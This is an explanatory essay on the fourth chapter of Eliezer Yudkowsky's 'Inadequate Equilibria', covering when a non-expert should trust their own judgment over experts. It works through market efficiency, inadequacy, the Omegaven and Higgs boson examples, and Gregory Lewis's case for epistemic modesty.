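# "Living in an Inadequate World": when to trust your judgment over experts

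## The question the chapter asks and the terms it uses

"Living in an Inadequate World" is the fourth chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria: Where and How Civilizations Get Stuck* (2017), a short book by the American decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The chapter is about when someone who is not an expert should act on their own conclusion against expert advice. For example, a patient might read about a treatment her doctor has never mentioned, or a newspaper reader might come to believe that a central bank has its policy wrong. Either may be right, but both have reason to doubt themselves, since trained people have spent their careers on the matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes the book as a meditation on when it is "rationally justifiable to act as if you know better" than the leading experts.

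The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the book on 16 November 2017. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of artificial intelligence, and it employed Yudkowsky as a senior research fellow. It had begun posting the chapters online in stages before the print and electronic editions came out, according to its November 2017 newsletter. The book "isn't about AI", according to MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017), but MIRI valued it as an account of the background models that its staff use to judge whether a project or a research program is promising. Yudkowsky has a stake in the question because MIRI does its research outside the universities, and he has had to explain why it might do better outside them.

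The book has seven chapters. In the first, Yudkowsky compares two ways of thinking about outperformance. Inadequacy analysis uses incentives and flows of information to predict where a society will do well or badly. Modest epistemology holds that people should distrust their own reasoning when it departs from what experts or most people think. Chapter 2 gives the definitions and explains how a society could, in principle, neglect an obvious improvement. Chapter 3 catalogs the reasons real societies do so. The last three chapters give examples of modesty in practice, argue against it, and explain why people find it attractive.

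Chapter 4 comes between the book's theoretical chapters and its polemical ones. The chapters before it are about systems, and a reader could accept all of them and still not know whether to believe a particular doctor. In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), Yudkowsky replaces the question "Can it be done?" with "How much work?". He distinguishes between deciding which of several disagreeing experts to believe, which takes fairly little work, and adding something new to a field, which takes a great deal. He also estimates how often in a lifetime a person should expect to succeed at each, and recommends betting money on one's judgments to find out how good they are. The chapter relies on terms from the earlier chapters.

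### Efficient, exploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky starts from financial markets. A price is efficient, relative to a particular person, when that person cannot predict the average amount by which it will change. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is

0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

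An investor who knows these odds can say that a rise is more likely than a fall and still have no reason to buy. A price is efficient for an observer who cannot predictably correct it, and the same price may be inefficient for a company insider who has seen the unpublished accounts. An efficient price need not be fair or even nearly accurate, and it can jump the next day when news arrives. Yudkowsky thinks that the prices of heavily traded shares are efficient for himself and nearly all his readers. The term also applies to estimates and results other than prices, which are efficient for anyone who cannot predictably improve on them.

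People who spot an error cannot always profit from it, though. Color Labs, a photo-sharing startup, raised $41 million from investors, including the prestigious firm Sequoia Capital. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News immediately predicted that it would fail. It did, and Apple bought the team for $7 million. The commenters had seen that the price was too high, but they could not profit because nobody can sell a startup's shares short. To sell short is to borrow an asset, sell it, and buy it back later, hopefully at a lower price. Short selling also pushes the price down, so without it the shares stay overpriced.

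Housing markets work the same way. Yudkowsky imagines a town, Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 buyers believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse and bring down house prices. The managers can bet against homebuilders or property funds, but they cannot borrow a particular house and sell it to an optimist. So the optimists bid against each other until half of them drop out, and the price ends up at a level that many informed people know is too high. The bubble is visible but, for nearly all of these people, not exploitable, meaning that they cannot gain by knowing better. The exceptions are those who already own a house in Boomville and can sell it, and those who were about to buy one and can rent instead.

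The example also leads to a prediction that doesn't follow from just saying "markets are irrational". Overpriced houses may be common, but houses on sale for clearly less than they will soon be worth should be scarce, because any investor can buy them. An ordinary buyer in an overheated market therefore has good reason to doubt an asking price but little reason to expect a bargain.

Small frictions can be enough to let an error persist. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, the betting site PredictIt at one point gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger international site Betfair gave her 80%. Before fees and taxes, a bet on Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and a bet on Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would together cost 80 cents and pay a dollar whoever won, a return of 25%. But Betfair was closed to Americans, and PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5%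 of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky looked into buying the Clinton contracts on PredictIt and could expect to make about $30 after fees and income tax, and the gap between the two prices persisted because closing it paid so little.

Adequacy is a property of a whole system and concerns what the system produces with its resources. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if someone has already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives for that little money. If such opportunities remain, it is inadequate at that rate. More generally, a system is inadequate when it fails to secure a widely wanted good that it could secure with the resources it has. Anyone claiming inadequacy should therefore specify both an input and an output, such as research hours and effective treatments, whereas a claim about exploitability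 requires specifying only what somebody hopes to gain.

That difference matters because an outsider may be able to gain one kind of benefit from a system but not another. Yudkowsky thought that medicine had neglected a simple idea for treating winter depression, which was to put far more light in the home. He did not expect to earn money or a reputation from the idea, because many capable people compete for both, but he did think he could use it to help his wife. He also believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, but saw no way to profit from this because investors had already priced the policy in.

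### Why an untaken opportunity is sometimes suspicious

Economists have an old joke about two colleagues walking down a street. One notices a $20 bill on the ground, and the other says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already. The second economist is misapplying a sound principle, and Yudkowsky uses the joke to show where the principle holds. On a quiet street, a $20 bill may well be real. He once asked a group of twenty fairly young people whether they had ever found one, and five had, one of them twice. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people who would have wanted the money have walked past and could have picked it up.

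How strongly an idea's being unused counts against it depends on the chance that somebody would have taken it up by now if it were good. Call that chance *q*, and suppose that nobody takes up bad ideas. Finding the idea unused then multiplies the odds that it is good by 1 − *q*. Someone who began at even odds and thinks *q* is 99% should come down to odds of 1 to 100. If *q* is only 50%, the odds fall to 1 to 2, which is still a one-in-three chance and may be well worth a small test.

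Yudkowsky's extreme example of what pushes *q* up is the short-term pricing of large companies' shares relative to one another. Firms pay people with physics doctorates very well to look for errors there, and pay them more when they find some. Results come back quickly, and thousands of traders can act on what they notice without asking permission. Each profitable trade also corrects the price. Yudkowsky says that he defers to the market completely in this area, and that an apparent opportunity should make him suspect his own reasoning first. Few other institutions come close to meeting these conditions. At a central bank, one committee sets policy. Its members receive no bonus when the economy grows, and an outsider who sees a mistake can't make a trade that would correct it, so the mistake could last for years.

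### Three causes of inadequacy

If many people want a good and the means to get it exist, something must be keeping them from it. Yudkowsky sorts the possible obstacles into three groups, which he admits are somewhat arbitrary.

**Deciders who do not benefit.** Some newborns cannot digest food and must be fed intravenously. For decades American hospitals gave them a formula whose fat came from soybean oil. Small studies suggested that replacing it with fish oil would prevent many cases of liver failure and death. A large trial could have settled the matter, but the researchers who ran it and the donors who paid for it would have gained little, because science gives most of the credit to whoever first reports an effect.

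Sometimes **information cannot reach the deciders**. The textbook example is a used car sale. A seller knows that her car is sound and worth $10,000. The buyer cannot check, so he offers $8,000 to allow for the risk of a dud, and she keeps the car. As other sellers of sound cars do the same, the cars still on the market get worse and offers drop further. An outsider who has found a real mistake in public policy has the same problem as the seller, because officials hear from hundreds of other equally insistent people and have no quick way to tell who is right.

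A **Nash equilibrium** is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. It can be bad for everyone in it. Craigslist, a classified ads website, had no system for buyers and sellers to rate each other. A rival site with ratings might have suited everybody better, but the first seller to move there would have found no buyers, and the first buyer no sellers, so each did best to stay.

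The equilibria matter most in the book because they explain how able, hardworking people can produce a system that works badly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a toy model of academic research. In the model, researchers will take on any project that promises at least two citations per working day, and funders will pay for any project that brings them enough prestige. If a project would save a great many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige, a researcher who cares only about saving lives can't find a funder for it, and a funder with the same motive can't find a qualified researcher. If only one side of the market were at fault, a single altruist on that side could fix the problem.

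The model shows how inadequacy can last, using made-up numbers and an assumption, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, that funders chase prestige. Yudkowsky adopts this assumption for the sake of the example, but relies on it rather heavily when he discusses real universities. Finding out how often inadequacy lasts, and in which fields, requires observation.

An inadequate system is usually hard to outcompete. Yudkowsky uses the term "Free Energy Fallacy" for the belief that one can take over a system merely by being better at its official purpose. If a system is supposed to make omelettes and makes terrible ones, the people inside it are probably competing fiercely over something else, such as publications or grants, and a newcomer with a better omelette has no advantage in that contest. The remaining opportunities tend to be small and local. For example, many specialists compete for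 grants to study depression, but they aren't competing to cure one particular person.

### Modest epistemology and the two views

Anyone who reasons in this way is trusting their own assessment of how competent other people are. Modest epistemology is a doctrine about that trust. Yudkowsky coined the name for a family of positions with similar motives. *Modest Epistemology*, a reference entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines it as the claim that average opinions are more accurate than individual ones, so individuals should move toward the average even when they have strong arguments for their own view. Other versions recommend deferring to experts or the academic mainstream. The entry distinguishes modesty from humility, the more general expectation that one will make mistakes. Yudkowsky rejects modesty but considers humility a virtue.

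Much of the dispute uses two terms from psychology. Taking the inside view of a case means judging it by its own details, and taking the outside view means judging it by how similar cases have usually gone. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* gives the example of someone who takes the inside view of a project, expects to complete a fifth of it each day, and predicts that it will take five days. The same person could take the outside view, recall that they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, and predict thirty days because this deadline is thirty days away. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the distinction. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which uses it early on, argues that the inside view leads to overly optimistic forecasts because people who take it base their predictions on plans and scenarios.

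The meaning of "outside view" has since widened. In arguments about expertise, the similar cases are often people. For example, someone taking the outside view of a patient who disagrees with her doctor considers how such patients generally fare, whatever her reasons. Modest epistemology gives that kind of evidence much more weight than her particular arguments.

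## Yudkowsky's case for judging each field separately

Yudkowsky rejects modesty, but he does not think people should generally trust themselves over doctors or central bankers. He wants them to judge each part of society separately, case by case, and to check the results whenever they can. They might have reason to trust a doctor on one question but not on another. Yudkowsky says he has both overrated and underrated American doctors.

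He thinks modest people tend to mistake this for a claim about status. On a trip to Europe, people who work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) asked him why MIRI thought it could do better than academia. He answered that MIRI lived on individual donations, so its researchers could take on long projects without having to publish constantly, though this meant falling behind in the competition for journal space. His listeners seemed to think he meant that MIRI was more prestigious than the universities. The claim about incentives could be true even if MIRI's staff were no more able than professors. Yudkowsky said only that the incentives looked helpful at first sight, and good incentives don't guarantee good research.

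He has a similar complaint about the writer Ozy Brennan, who said that people who discover that everyone in the world is insane can either stop being insane and collect the gains everyone else has missed, or assume they are probably insane too and limit the damage. Yudkowsky objects that this turns a question about the world into a question about what sort of person to be. He says that people who want to know whether there are goblins in the closet should open the closet. Brennan read a draft and basically agreed, but preferred a different framework.

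### Theory, habit and results

The method has three steps. The first is to build an explicit theory of the field, covering who makes the decisions, what they gain from deciding well, and whether anyone who spots an error can correct it. The theory should include what makes a system efficient as well as what makes it fail. Almost every institution has some bad incentive, so someone who looks only for causes of failure will almost always find one.

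The second step is to correct a habit of giving the same answer everywhere. Some people always answer "no". They would never try a stronger light treatment for winter depression, for example, because they assume a diligent researcher must already have tried it. Others always answer "yes", and Yudkowsky has watched them rush into problems where doing better work on the thing they cared about gave them no advantage. He imagines one of them dismissing physicists' views on the Higgs boson because physicists belong to a broken academic system. Neither habit helps anyone judge a particular field, because the answer doesn't depend on what the field is like.

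A person then fine-tunes their judgment against reality by acting or betting on each judgment they make about a field and adjusting the next one according to what happened.

Yudkowsky thinks people can usually notice that something is broken without the theory. They can learn from economists' blogs, or from friends who have been patients, that American health care works badly. He expects the theory to be most useful to people who have seen a failure directly and then argued themselves out of believing it. He concedes that a determined person can find one cause of failure in any field and declare the field exploitable, and that no rule will prevent this. The method therefore depends heavily on how well people test the causes they propose.

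### Testing a proposed cause

Yudkowsky blames bad incentives and poor information for the slow move from soybean oil to fish oil in intravenous formula for newborns. As an example of a bad explanation, he gives the simpler theory that parents don't really care about their babies and only pretend to be sad when they die. This theory even fits one of his categories, since the parents help make the decisions and the babies suffer the consequences.

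The theory predicts that few parents would make an extraordinary effort to get the better formula. But when it was illegal to sell Omegaven, the fish-oil product, across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to buy it from Boston Children's Hospital. Yudkowsky counts this as evidence against the theory, which he considers an example of false cynicism.

The online petition *Change compassionate use guidelines to expand access for Omegaven* is further evidence of such efforts. In it, a parent describes a four-year-old son who weighed only 26 pounds but could not have Omegaven until his liver got worse, under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Cost was also an obstacle. Before the FDA approved Omegaven, it could cost $1,000 to $1,200 a month for a child, and most insurers did not cover it, according to Children's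 Miracle Network Hospitals' *Treatment for neonates funded with donations*.

This is good evidence against the claim that parents in general do not care. It is weaker evidence about the average parent, because parents who drive for hours or start petitions are probably the most devoted and best informed. A better test would measure what share of the parents who knew about Omegaven tried to get it. Many of the others may have done nothing because they did not know about it. In chapter 3, a fictional economist guesses that at most 10% of the population believes that the FDA in general is killing people, and that perhaps one in a thousand of those people knows the relevant biochemistry, which would be one person in 10,000.

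Yudkowsky adds that finding one cause of a failure makes other possible causes less likely, because there is only so much failure to explain. Suppose a system fails if and only if it has at least one of two independent faults, each present in 10% of systems. When a system fails, each fault has a probability of 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If an investigator then confirms the first fault, the probability of the second drops back to 10%, because the first is enough to explain the failure. Real systems often have several faults at once, as Yudkowsky says, but an investigator needs separate evidence for each one.

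Aaronson doubts that incentive-based explanations are needed as often as the book implies. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he traced the problem to one person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off but chose not to. Douglas Knight, a commenter on his review, suggested that much of the Omegaven problem had a similarly simple cause, the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval.

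Later events are consistent with Knight's suggestion. According to Texas Children's (2018), doctors there and at two other hospitals had worked toward approval of Omegaven for more than ten years before the FDA granted it on 27 July 2018. FDA staff explained in AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018) that researchers had started both studies the agency reviewed. But a company may decline to seek approval because it expects to earn too little from it, so the cause Knight suggested could itself result from incentives.

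The approval also raises the question of how much failure there was to explain. Chapter 3 quotes a popular nutrition book on a trial in babies, in which 4 of the 42 who received fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, against 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil. The babies on fish oil already had liver damage when they started it. The FDA approved Omegaven for children whose livers intravenous feeding had already harmed, and AAP News says that its safety and effectiveness for preventing the harm "have not been established". The two studies compared treated children with the records of earlier patients, a design that could not show that Omegaven was better than soybean oil. Yudkowsky may still be right about the formula, and the lack of a large trial is part of his complaint. But he was more confident about the number of preventable deaths than this evidence justifies, and overestimating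 a failure can lead people to infer causes that don't exist.

### How much work it takes

Someone who finds a real failure still has to decide whether they can do anything about it. An acquaintance once thought Yudkowsky believed that science was slow because scientists were stupid. On that view, huge breakthroughs could come from people in their social circle going into biotechnology, or from scientists taking a course at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Yudkowsky replied, "You can't lift a ten-pound weight with one pound of force!" He thought research might conceivably speed up if the center had twenty times its budget, spent four years testing its techniques, and then trained promising graduate students for a year.

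This is why he prefers "How much work?" to "Can it be done?". He gives rough frequencies for three kinds of achievement.

| Task | Work required | How often to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially improve on what a field knows | Years | 0 to 2 times in a life |
| Combine existing dissenting work into something that beats the next-best option, for your own use | A few weeks of research, a lot of testing and occasional help | About once a year |
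| Pick a side in an existing dispute among experts | Enough to follow the arguments and notice strong signs of who is reliable | Many times |

Yudkowsky offers no data for these frequencies, and they are best read as a warning about proportions. Someone who thinks they improve on a new field every month is almost certainly mistaken, but someone who often sides with one group of economists against another may be doing fine. He allows that a few people will make more than two contributions of the first kind, but he regards anyone who counts more than ten of their own as a crackpot.

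His example of the first kind is his work in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. He developed his own theory, partly from existing ideas, and others quickly improved on it. He describes this as a significant event in his life. When he reads scholarship in other fields, he "almost never" thinks he could improve on it, except in a few unusually weak subfields.

Picking a side takes far less work. Yudkowsky compares it to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometer race, rather than winning it yourself. On the Bank of Japan, for example, he believed economists who had already proposed a better policy instead of working one out himself. He had tried to follow their arguments and watched for a while to see whose short-term predictions came true. Even this is hard in absolute terms, and he admits that many people who look for correct contrarians end up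 trusting faith healers. Robin Hanson quotes all three levels in *Why Be Contrarian?* and contrasts them with the modest view that people can't trust the reasoning that tells them they are an exception.

The middle level is the least familiar, and Yudkowsky's most elaborate attempt at it failed. In 2014 he designed a ketogenic meal-replacement drink to control his weight. A ketogenic diet contains so little carbohydrate that the body runs largely on ketones, which the liver makes from fat. He spent several weeks on research and then months adjusting the recipe.

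He had two reasons to think he could beat the existing options. Amateur recipes used standard multivitamin powders, which he believed had too much manganese and the wrong form of selenium. The commercial products for children with epilepsy, which doctors sometimes treat with ketogenic diets, relied mostly on soybean oil. They left out medium-chain triglycerides, fats that the liver turns directly into ketones, although academic researchers recommended them. He took all of these ideas about nutrition from other people.

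The drink did not work for long-term weight control. Yudkowsky's recipe may still have been the best ketogenic drink available, although he cites no studies for his claims about manganese and selenium. He could compare ingredients by reading, but not find out whether any such drink would keep his weight down. Combining existing work doesn't fill the gaps in it. The yearly figure also can't be read as a success rate, because Yudkowsky includes his ketogenic experiments among the examples of it. A few weeks of research may justify trying something that will probably fail, as long as the trial is cheap and safe.

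### Startups

Yudkowsky places judging a startup idea at the same middle level, if the business doesn't depend on a hard scientific problem. But he is much more pessimistic about making money than about solving a personal problem. He says that even people who know a better way of doing something will fail to make money from it "99 times out of 100".

One reason is competition. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) of *Inadequate Equilibria* observes that a market economy is very good at finding ways to make money. If a better method were enough to make a profit, somebody would probably be using it. If nobody is, there is usually another obstacle, like the one that protects Craigslist from rivals. Yudkowsky expects that whoever eventually profits will have some rare resource or skill, perhaps just the charisma to raise a lot of venture capital.

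Yudkowsky compares a founder's search for an idea to the work of computer security researchers, who search a large system for the rare lines of code that contain a weakness. They do not choose twenty lines and resolve to break in through them, because most lines have no weakness to find. In the same way, a founder should keep scanning until they find an unusual case that might work, rather than pick an industry at random and talk themselves into believing that they can beat the companies in it.

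Scanning alone is not enough. Suppose that one idea in 100 is profitable, and that a founder judges both good and bad ideas correctly 90% of the time. If she considers 1,000 ideas, she will approve 9 of the 10 good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so an idea she likes has only a 9-in-108 chance of being good, or about 8%. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise this to about 45%. The first idea that looks good is probably bad, so she needs a further test, such as asking customers to pay, before she quits her job.

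Yudkowsky thinks an unusually good idea may be worth trying if the founders can also solve the ordinary problems of running a startup, and they don't need a talent nobody else has to do so. Evidence on founders suggests that this condition matters a great deal. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) linked American administrative records on firms, workers and owners. The founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new firms were 45 on average when they started. Founders who had already worked in the same industry succeeded at much higher rates.

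The study can't confirm the figure of 99 in 100, because it covers only firms that people started and not the ideas they rejected. It also doesn't show why experience helps. Experienced founders may see better opportunities, or they may have more savings and better contacts. Either way, the finding is evidence against concluding from the chapter that a clever outsider can spot a broken industry and profit from it. Someone looking for such an opportunity will probably do better in an industry they have worked in.

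### The Higgs boson bet

At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky urges readers to "update hard" on their successes and failures and to bet real money on their judgments. His example is a bet he lost about the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted decades earlier as part of the Standard Model, their main theory of particles and forces. When experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible masses, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find it. He had been reading attacks on string theory, a more speculative branch of physics, and doubted that theorists could predict a new kind of particle with better than 9-to-1 confidence.

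Let *p* be the probability that the particle exists, before any searching. If its mass is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, a search that covers 90% of the range and finds nothing leaves a probability of

0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 90%, this is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%. At that prior, the bet against the particle had an expected profit of about $1.30. It breaks even when *p* is 10/11, or about 91%, so at any higher prior Yudkowsky should have expected to lose money.

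The weak point is the assumption that all masses were equally likely. In November 2011 the two main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva excluded masses from 141 to 476 GeV (a unit of particle mass) with 95% confidence, according to Symmetry's *Favored Higgs hiding spot remains after most complete search yet* (2011). An earlier collider had excluded masses below 114 GeV. Only 7% of the range between 114 and 476 GeV was left, which is close to the situation Yudkowsky describes, though he doesn't date his bet. But the CMS collaboration, which runs one of the two experiments, pointed out that indirect measurements most favored the low masses that remained. Those measurements already counted against a mass above 180 GeV, according to Physics World's *Hunt for the Higgs enters endgame*.

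That changes the bet considerably. If 180 GeV is treated as a firm upper limit, which is a simplification, and the probability is spread evenly between 114 and 180 GeV, the exclusion leaves 27 of the 66 GeV, or 41% of the range. A prior of 90% then falls only to 79%, and at 79% Yudkowsky should have expected to lose about $14 of his $25. An even bet against the particle is fair only if the prior was below about 71%.

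Physicists announced the discovery in 2012, at a mass of about 125 GeV. Yudkowsky concluded that they could make such predictions with more than 90% confidence. He became much more willing to believe in things such as dark matter and dark energy, and he stopped making bets of that kind. This was a reasonable response, but a lost bet shows only that something in the reasoning may have been wrong. He could have trusted physicists too little, or he could have misjudged how much the searches had lowered the probability of a discovery. The second mistake would give him no reason to change his mind about dark matter.

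To estimate how far the discovery should have moved him, suppose he was undecided between two views of theoretical physics, one on which such predictions are right 99% of the time and one on which they are right half the time. If all masses were equally likely, the failure to find the particle in 90% of the range should have shifted the odds toward the second view by a factor of five. Finding it in the last tenth should have shifted them back by a factor of ten. The discovery was therefore strong evidence when it came, but much of its effect was to reverse an earlier mistake, and over the whole episode the odds in favor of the first view should only have doubled.

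### When to update hard

Yudkowsky's advice is for people who have theorized about a field, or generalized from other people's experiences, but have never tested their own judgment in it. They can learn a lot from a single result. He thinks it makes sense to call that result "just an anecdote" only if someone already has about thirty others. A standard formula for estimating a success rate from scratch, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), illustrates the difference. One success in one attempt raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. After 15 successes in 30 attempts, one more success raises it from 50% to less than 52%.

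A single result should also change a belief only slightly when that result was likely whether or not the belief is true. Suppose that 90% of colds clear up within two weeks without treatment, and that a remedy would raise this to 95%. A patient who takes the remedy and recovers within two weeks should raise the odds that it works by about 6%. A single result should likewise count for little when others have already collected thousands of results under similar conditions, or when someone hears only about the successes.

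Yudkowsky answers that anyone who updates too far can correct the mistake when more results come in, but this is true only if they keep collecting results. A patient who stops seeing a good doctor after one wrong diagnosis will not learn about the doctor's next twenty correct ones.

Betting helps because people have to state their odds in advance, and it makes a failure harder to explain away. A $25 bet was enough for Yudkowsky to notice his mistake. But a bet needs a question that will have a clear answer, so nobody can settle a bet on how well civilization understands nutrition. Someone trying a new diet could instead bet on what they will weigh in a year.

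## The case for deferring to experts, and the replies

Modest epistemology has serious defenders, and some of their arguments are mathematical. The software developer Hal Finney made an early case for it in a 2007 blog post, *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. He proposed that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than his own judgment. In his view, people should therefore follow the majority unless they have strong reasons not to, and feeling sure of their own opinion isn't one, because overconfidence is so common.

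Finney pictures opinions on a question as a bell curve, with the truth somewhere to one side of the peak. People who are closer to the truth than the average opinion is would do better to ignore the average, but they always make up less than half of the population. With a normal distribution, their share is about 8% if the average is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely opinions spread), and 34% if it is wrong by half of one. So even on Finney's picture, a third of people might be right to keep their own opinion. Deferring still makes sense for most people if they can't tell whether they belong to that third.

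### Two peers and a tree

Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, defends a much stronger view in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than the opinion of one other epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as likely to be right as you are, and that you should give experts more. Lewis compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and the experts' brains to an atomic clock, because checking the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock.

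His main argument concerns two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share all their reasons, Adam is 80% confident that it is and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only these numbers, and that the two are equally reliable, has no reason to favor either and should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too.

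A common way to score such estimates is to count an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0, then square the estimate's distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while an estimate of 60% scores 0.16. If it isn't, they average 0.40 and the 60% estimate scores 0.36. The 60% estimate is therefore 0.04 better than their average score in both cases. It is always worse than the closer of their two estimates, so the argument depends on neither of them knowing whose is closer.

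Adam might want to give his own reasons extra weight, since he knows them best. Lewis answers that the 80% already reflects them. If Adam averages the 60% with his 80% again, he gets 70%, which gives his judgment three times the weight of Beatrice's. In academic philosophy, Elga (2007) defends the same rule in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calling it the "equal weight view" and arguing that denying it leads to absurdity.

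The rule needs some refinement. In *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, Robin Hanson asks which kind of average to take, and the choice can matter a lot. The ordinary average of 99% and 50% is 74.5%, but the geometric average of the odds gives about 91%. Lewis also quotes an example from Finney in which no average works. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. Each learns that a different one is heads and says 50%. Either would have said 0% after seeing tails, so once they hear each other's answers, both should move to 100%.

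Lewis concedes that simple averaging isn't quite right and trusts that a more precise rule would give much the same results. This is plausible for Adam and Beatrice, who have shared everything they know, but less so when each expert knows something the others don't.

### Averaging many judges

Averaging becomes more accurate as the number of people grows. Lewis gives the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar, where the average guess is usually closer than nearly all the individual ones. If the guesses scatter independently around the true number, the typical error of the average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error by a factor of about three, and averaging a hundred cuts it by a factor of ten.

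Independence matters a great deal here. If one judge's typical error is *s* and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* judges is

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Suppose that the experts in a field trained on the same textbooks and their errors correlate at 0.25. The average of a hundred experts' estimates then has a typical error of 0.51*s*, and adding a million more experts would barely reduce it. The correlation makes the crowd less accurate than independent experts would be, but it doesn't help the lone amateur, because the crowd's error is still about half that of a typical member.

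A bias that all the judges share is a bigger problem, because averaging can't cancel errors that go in the same direction. Someone who could detect the bias and correct for it would beat the average. Yudkowsky's inadequacy analysis is largely a search for such biases, since a bad incentive can push a whole field the same way.

### "How are you better?"

Someone who has found such a bias still has to show that they would do better. Lewis asks anyone who debunks a field, "How are you better?", and describes several ways the debunker can fail to answer. Economists may have a poor record of prediction, but that gives no advantage to an amateur whose record is no better. Political bias may distort economics, but amateurs have political biases too. Drug companies want favorable results whether or not a drug works, but those results are easier to get when it does, so their research still leans toward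 the truth. And even if a whole profession is hopeless, thoughtful outsiders who have studied the subject may also disagree with the debunker.

Lewis is just as wary of arguments that seem decisive. A student in a first economics course may learn that a minimum wage must put low-paid workers out of work. But when 38 American experts were polled, they were fairly evenly divided on whether it would. They all know the first-year argument, so they probably know something the student doesn't. Lewis recommends that people who think they have new evidence show it to experts and see whether the experts change their minds.

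I find no good general answer to this in the book, so a theory that experts have bad incentives should often lower someone's confidence in the experts without raising their confidence in their own alternative.

 

However, Lewis allows more exceptions than his slogan suggests. He accepts that people are the best authorities on their own tastes and circumstances, and he would generally believe someone who said that a diet had helped their back pain. He would object only if they went on to claim that doctors know nothing about backs. His view therefore mostly permits Yudkowsky's attempt to treat his wife's winter depression.

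Lewis also doubts that anyone is good at choosing when to dissent. His impression, for which he gives no count, is that even people with a reputation as correct contrarians are wrong more often than right, like venture capitalists whose few successes pay for many failures.

### Problems for the modest view

People who defer must first choose whom to defer to. In the early 1940s, most experts on explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was. The choice is harder still for religion, since most people believe in God, most philosophers do not, and most philosophers of religion do. Lewis puts the probability of theism at about 10%. He gives less weight to the number of believers because they did not form their beliefs independently, and to the philosophers of religion because believers are more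 likely to enter that field. These adjustments are reasonable, but he had to use his own judgment to make them.

Yudkowsky describes an acquaintance who suggested treating every brain as a receiver that produces opinions, with no presumption that one's own is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the acquaintance didn't believe in God, then, as most people do. "Just no," the acquaintance replied. Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same about interpretations of quantum mechanics that he rejects. This is a good objection to simply going by majority opinion. Lewis can reply that people need some judgments of their own to start with, just as scientists need their senses to read their instruments, but can still defer on most questions after that.

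Strong modesty also seems to defeat itself, since most philosophers reject it. Finney answers that overconfidence could hardly have led him to a doctrine of distrusting himself. Lewis proposes being modest about everything except modesty, and points out that many theories of belief run into trouble when applied to themselves. Neither answer removes the objection. People can be overconfident about any doctrine, including a doctrine of humility, and Lewis admits that his exception is inelegant.

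He has a better answer to the worry that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. People can keep two estimates, one "by my lights" and one that takes everybody else's views into account. Adam can tell others 80% and still bet as though the probability were 60%. Sharing the "by my lights" estimate also keeps people from counting the same opinion twice. Suppose a third peer, Charlie, privately thinks 40%. The average of the three private views is about 53%, but if Beatrice has already moved to 60% and announces that number, Charlie will calculate 60%, because her number already includes part of Adam's opinion.

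Lewis cites Scott Sumner, the economist whose arguments persuaded Yudkowsky that the Bank of Japan was wrong, as someone who keeps two estimates. Sumner argues for his own theories but says that an economist like him who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Yudkowsky apparently adopted Sumner's view more readily than Sumner would act on it. Lewis admits that many researchers might find this attitude hard to sustain, because it could mean spending a career on an idea they think is probably wrong.

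### Evidence about your own reliability

In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky's basic reply to modesty is what he told Ozy Brennan, that people who want to know whether there are goblins in the closet should look in the closet. This is a good reason not to treat deference as a sign of good character. But Lewis could agree, since expert opinion is also evidence about what is in the closet.

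Yudkowsky's stronger reply is that people can have evidence of their own reliability. He reconstructs the modest argument as a rule that you should place yourself in the broad class of people who think they reason unusually well, find out how often they are wrong, and ignore whatever distinguishes you from the rest. In his example, if a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies that you have a 33% chance of being asleep now. But being awake differs from dreaming in many ways, and you can use those differences to tell that you are awake, even if dreamers fail to use them.

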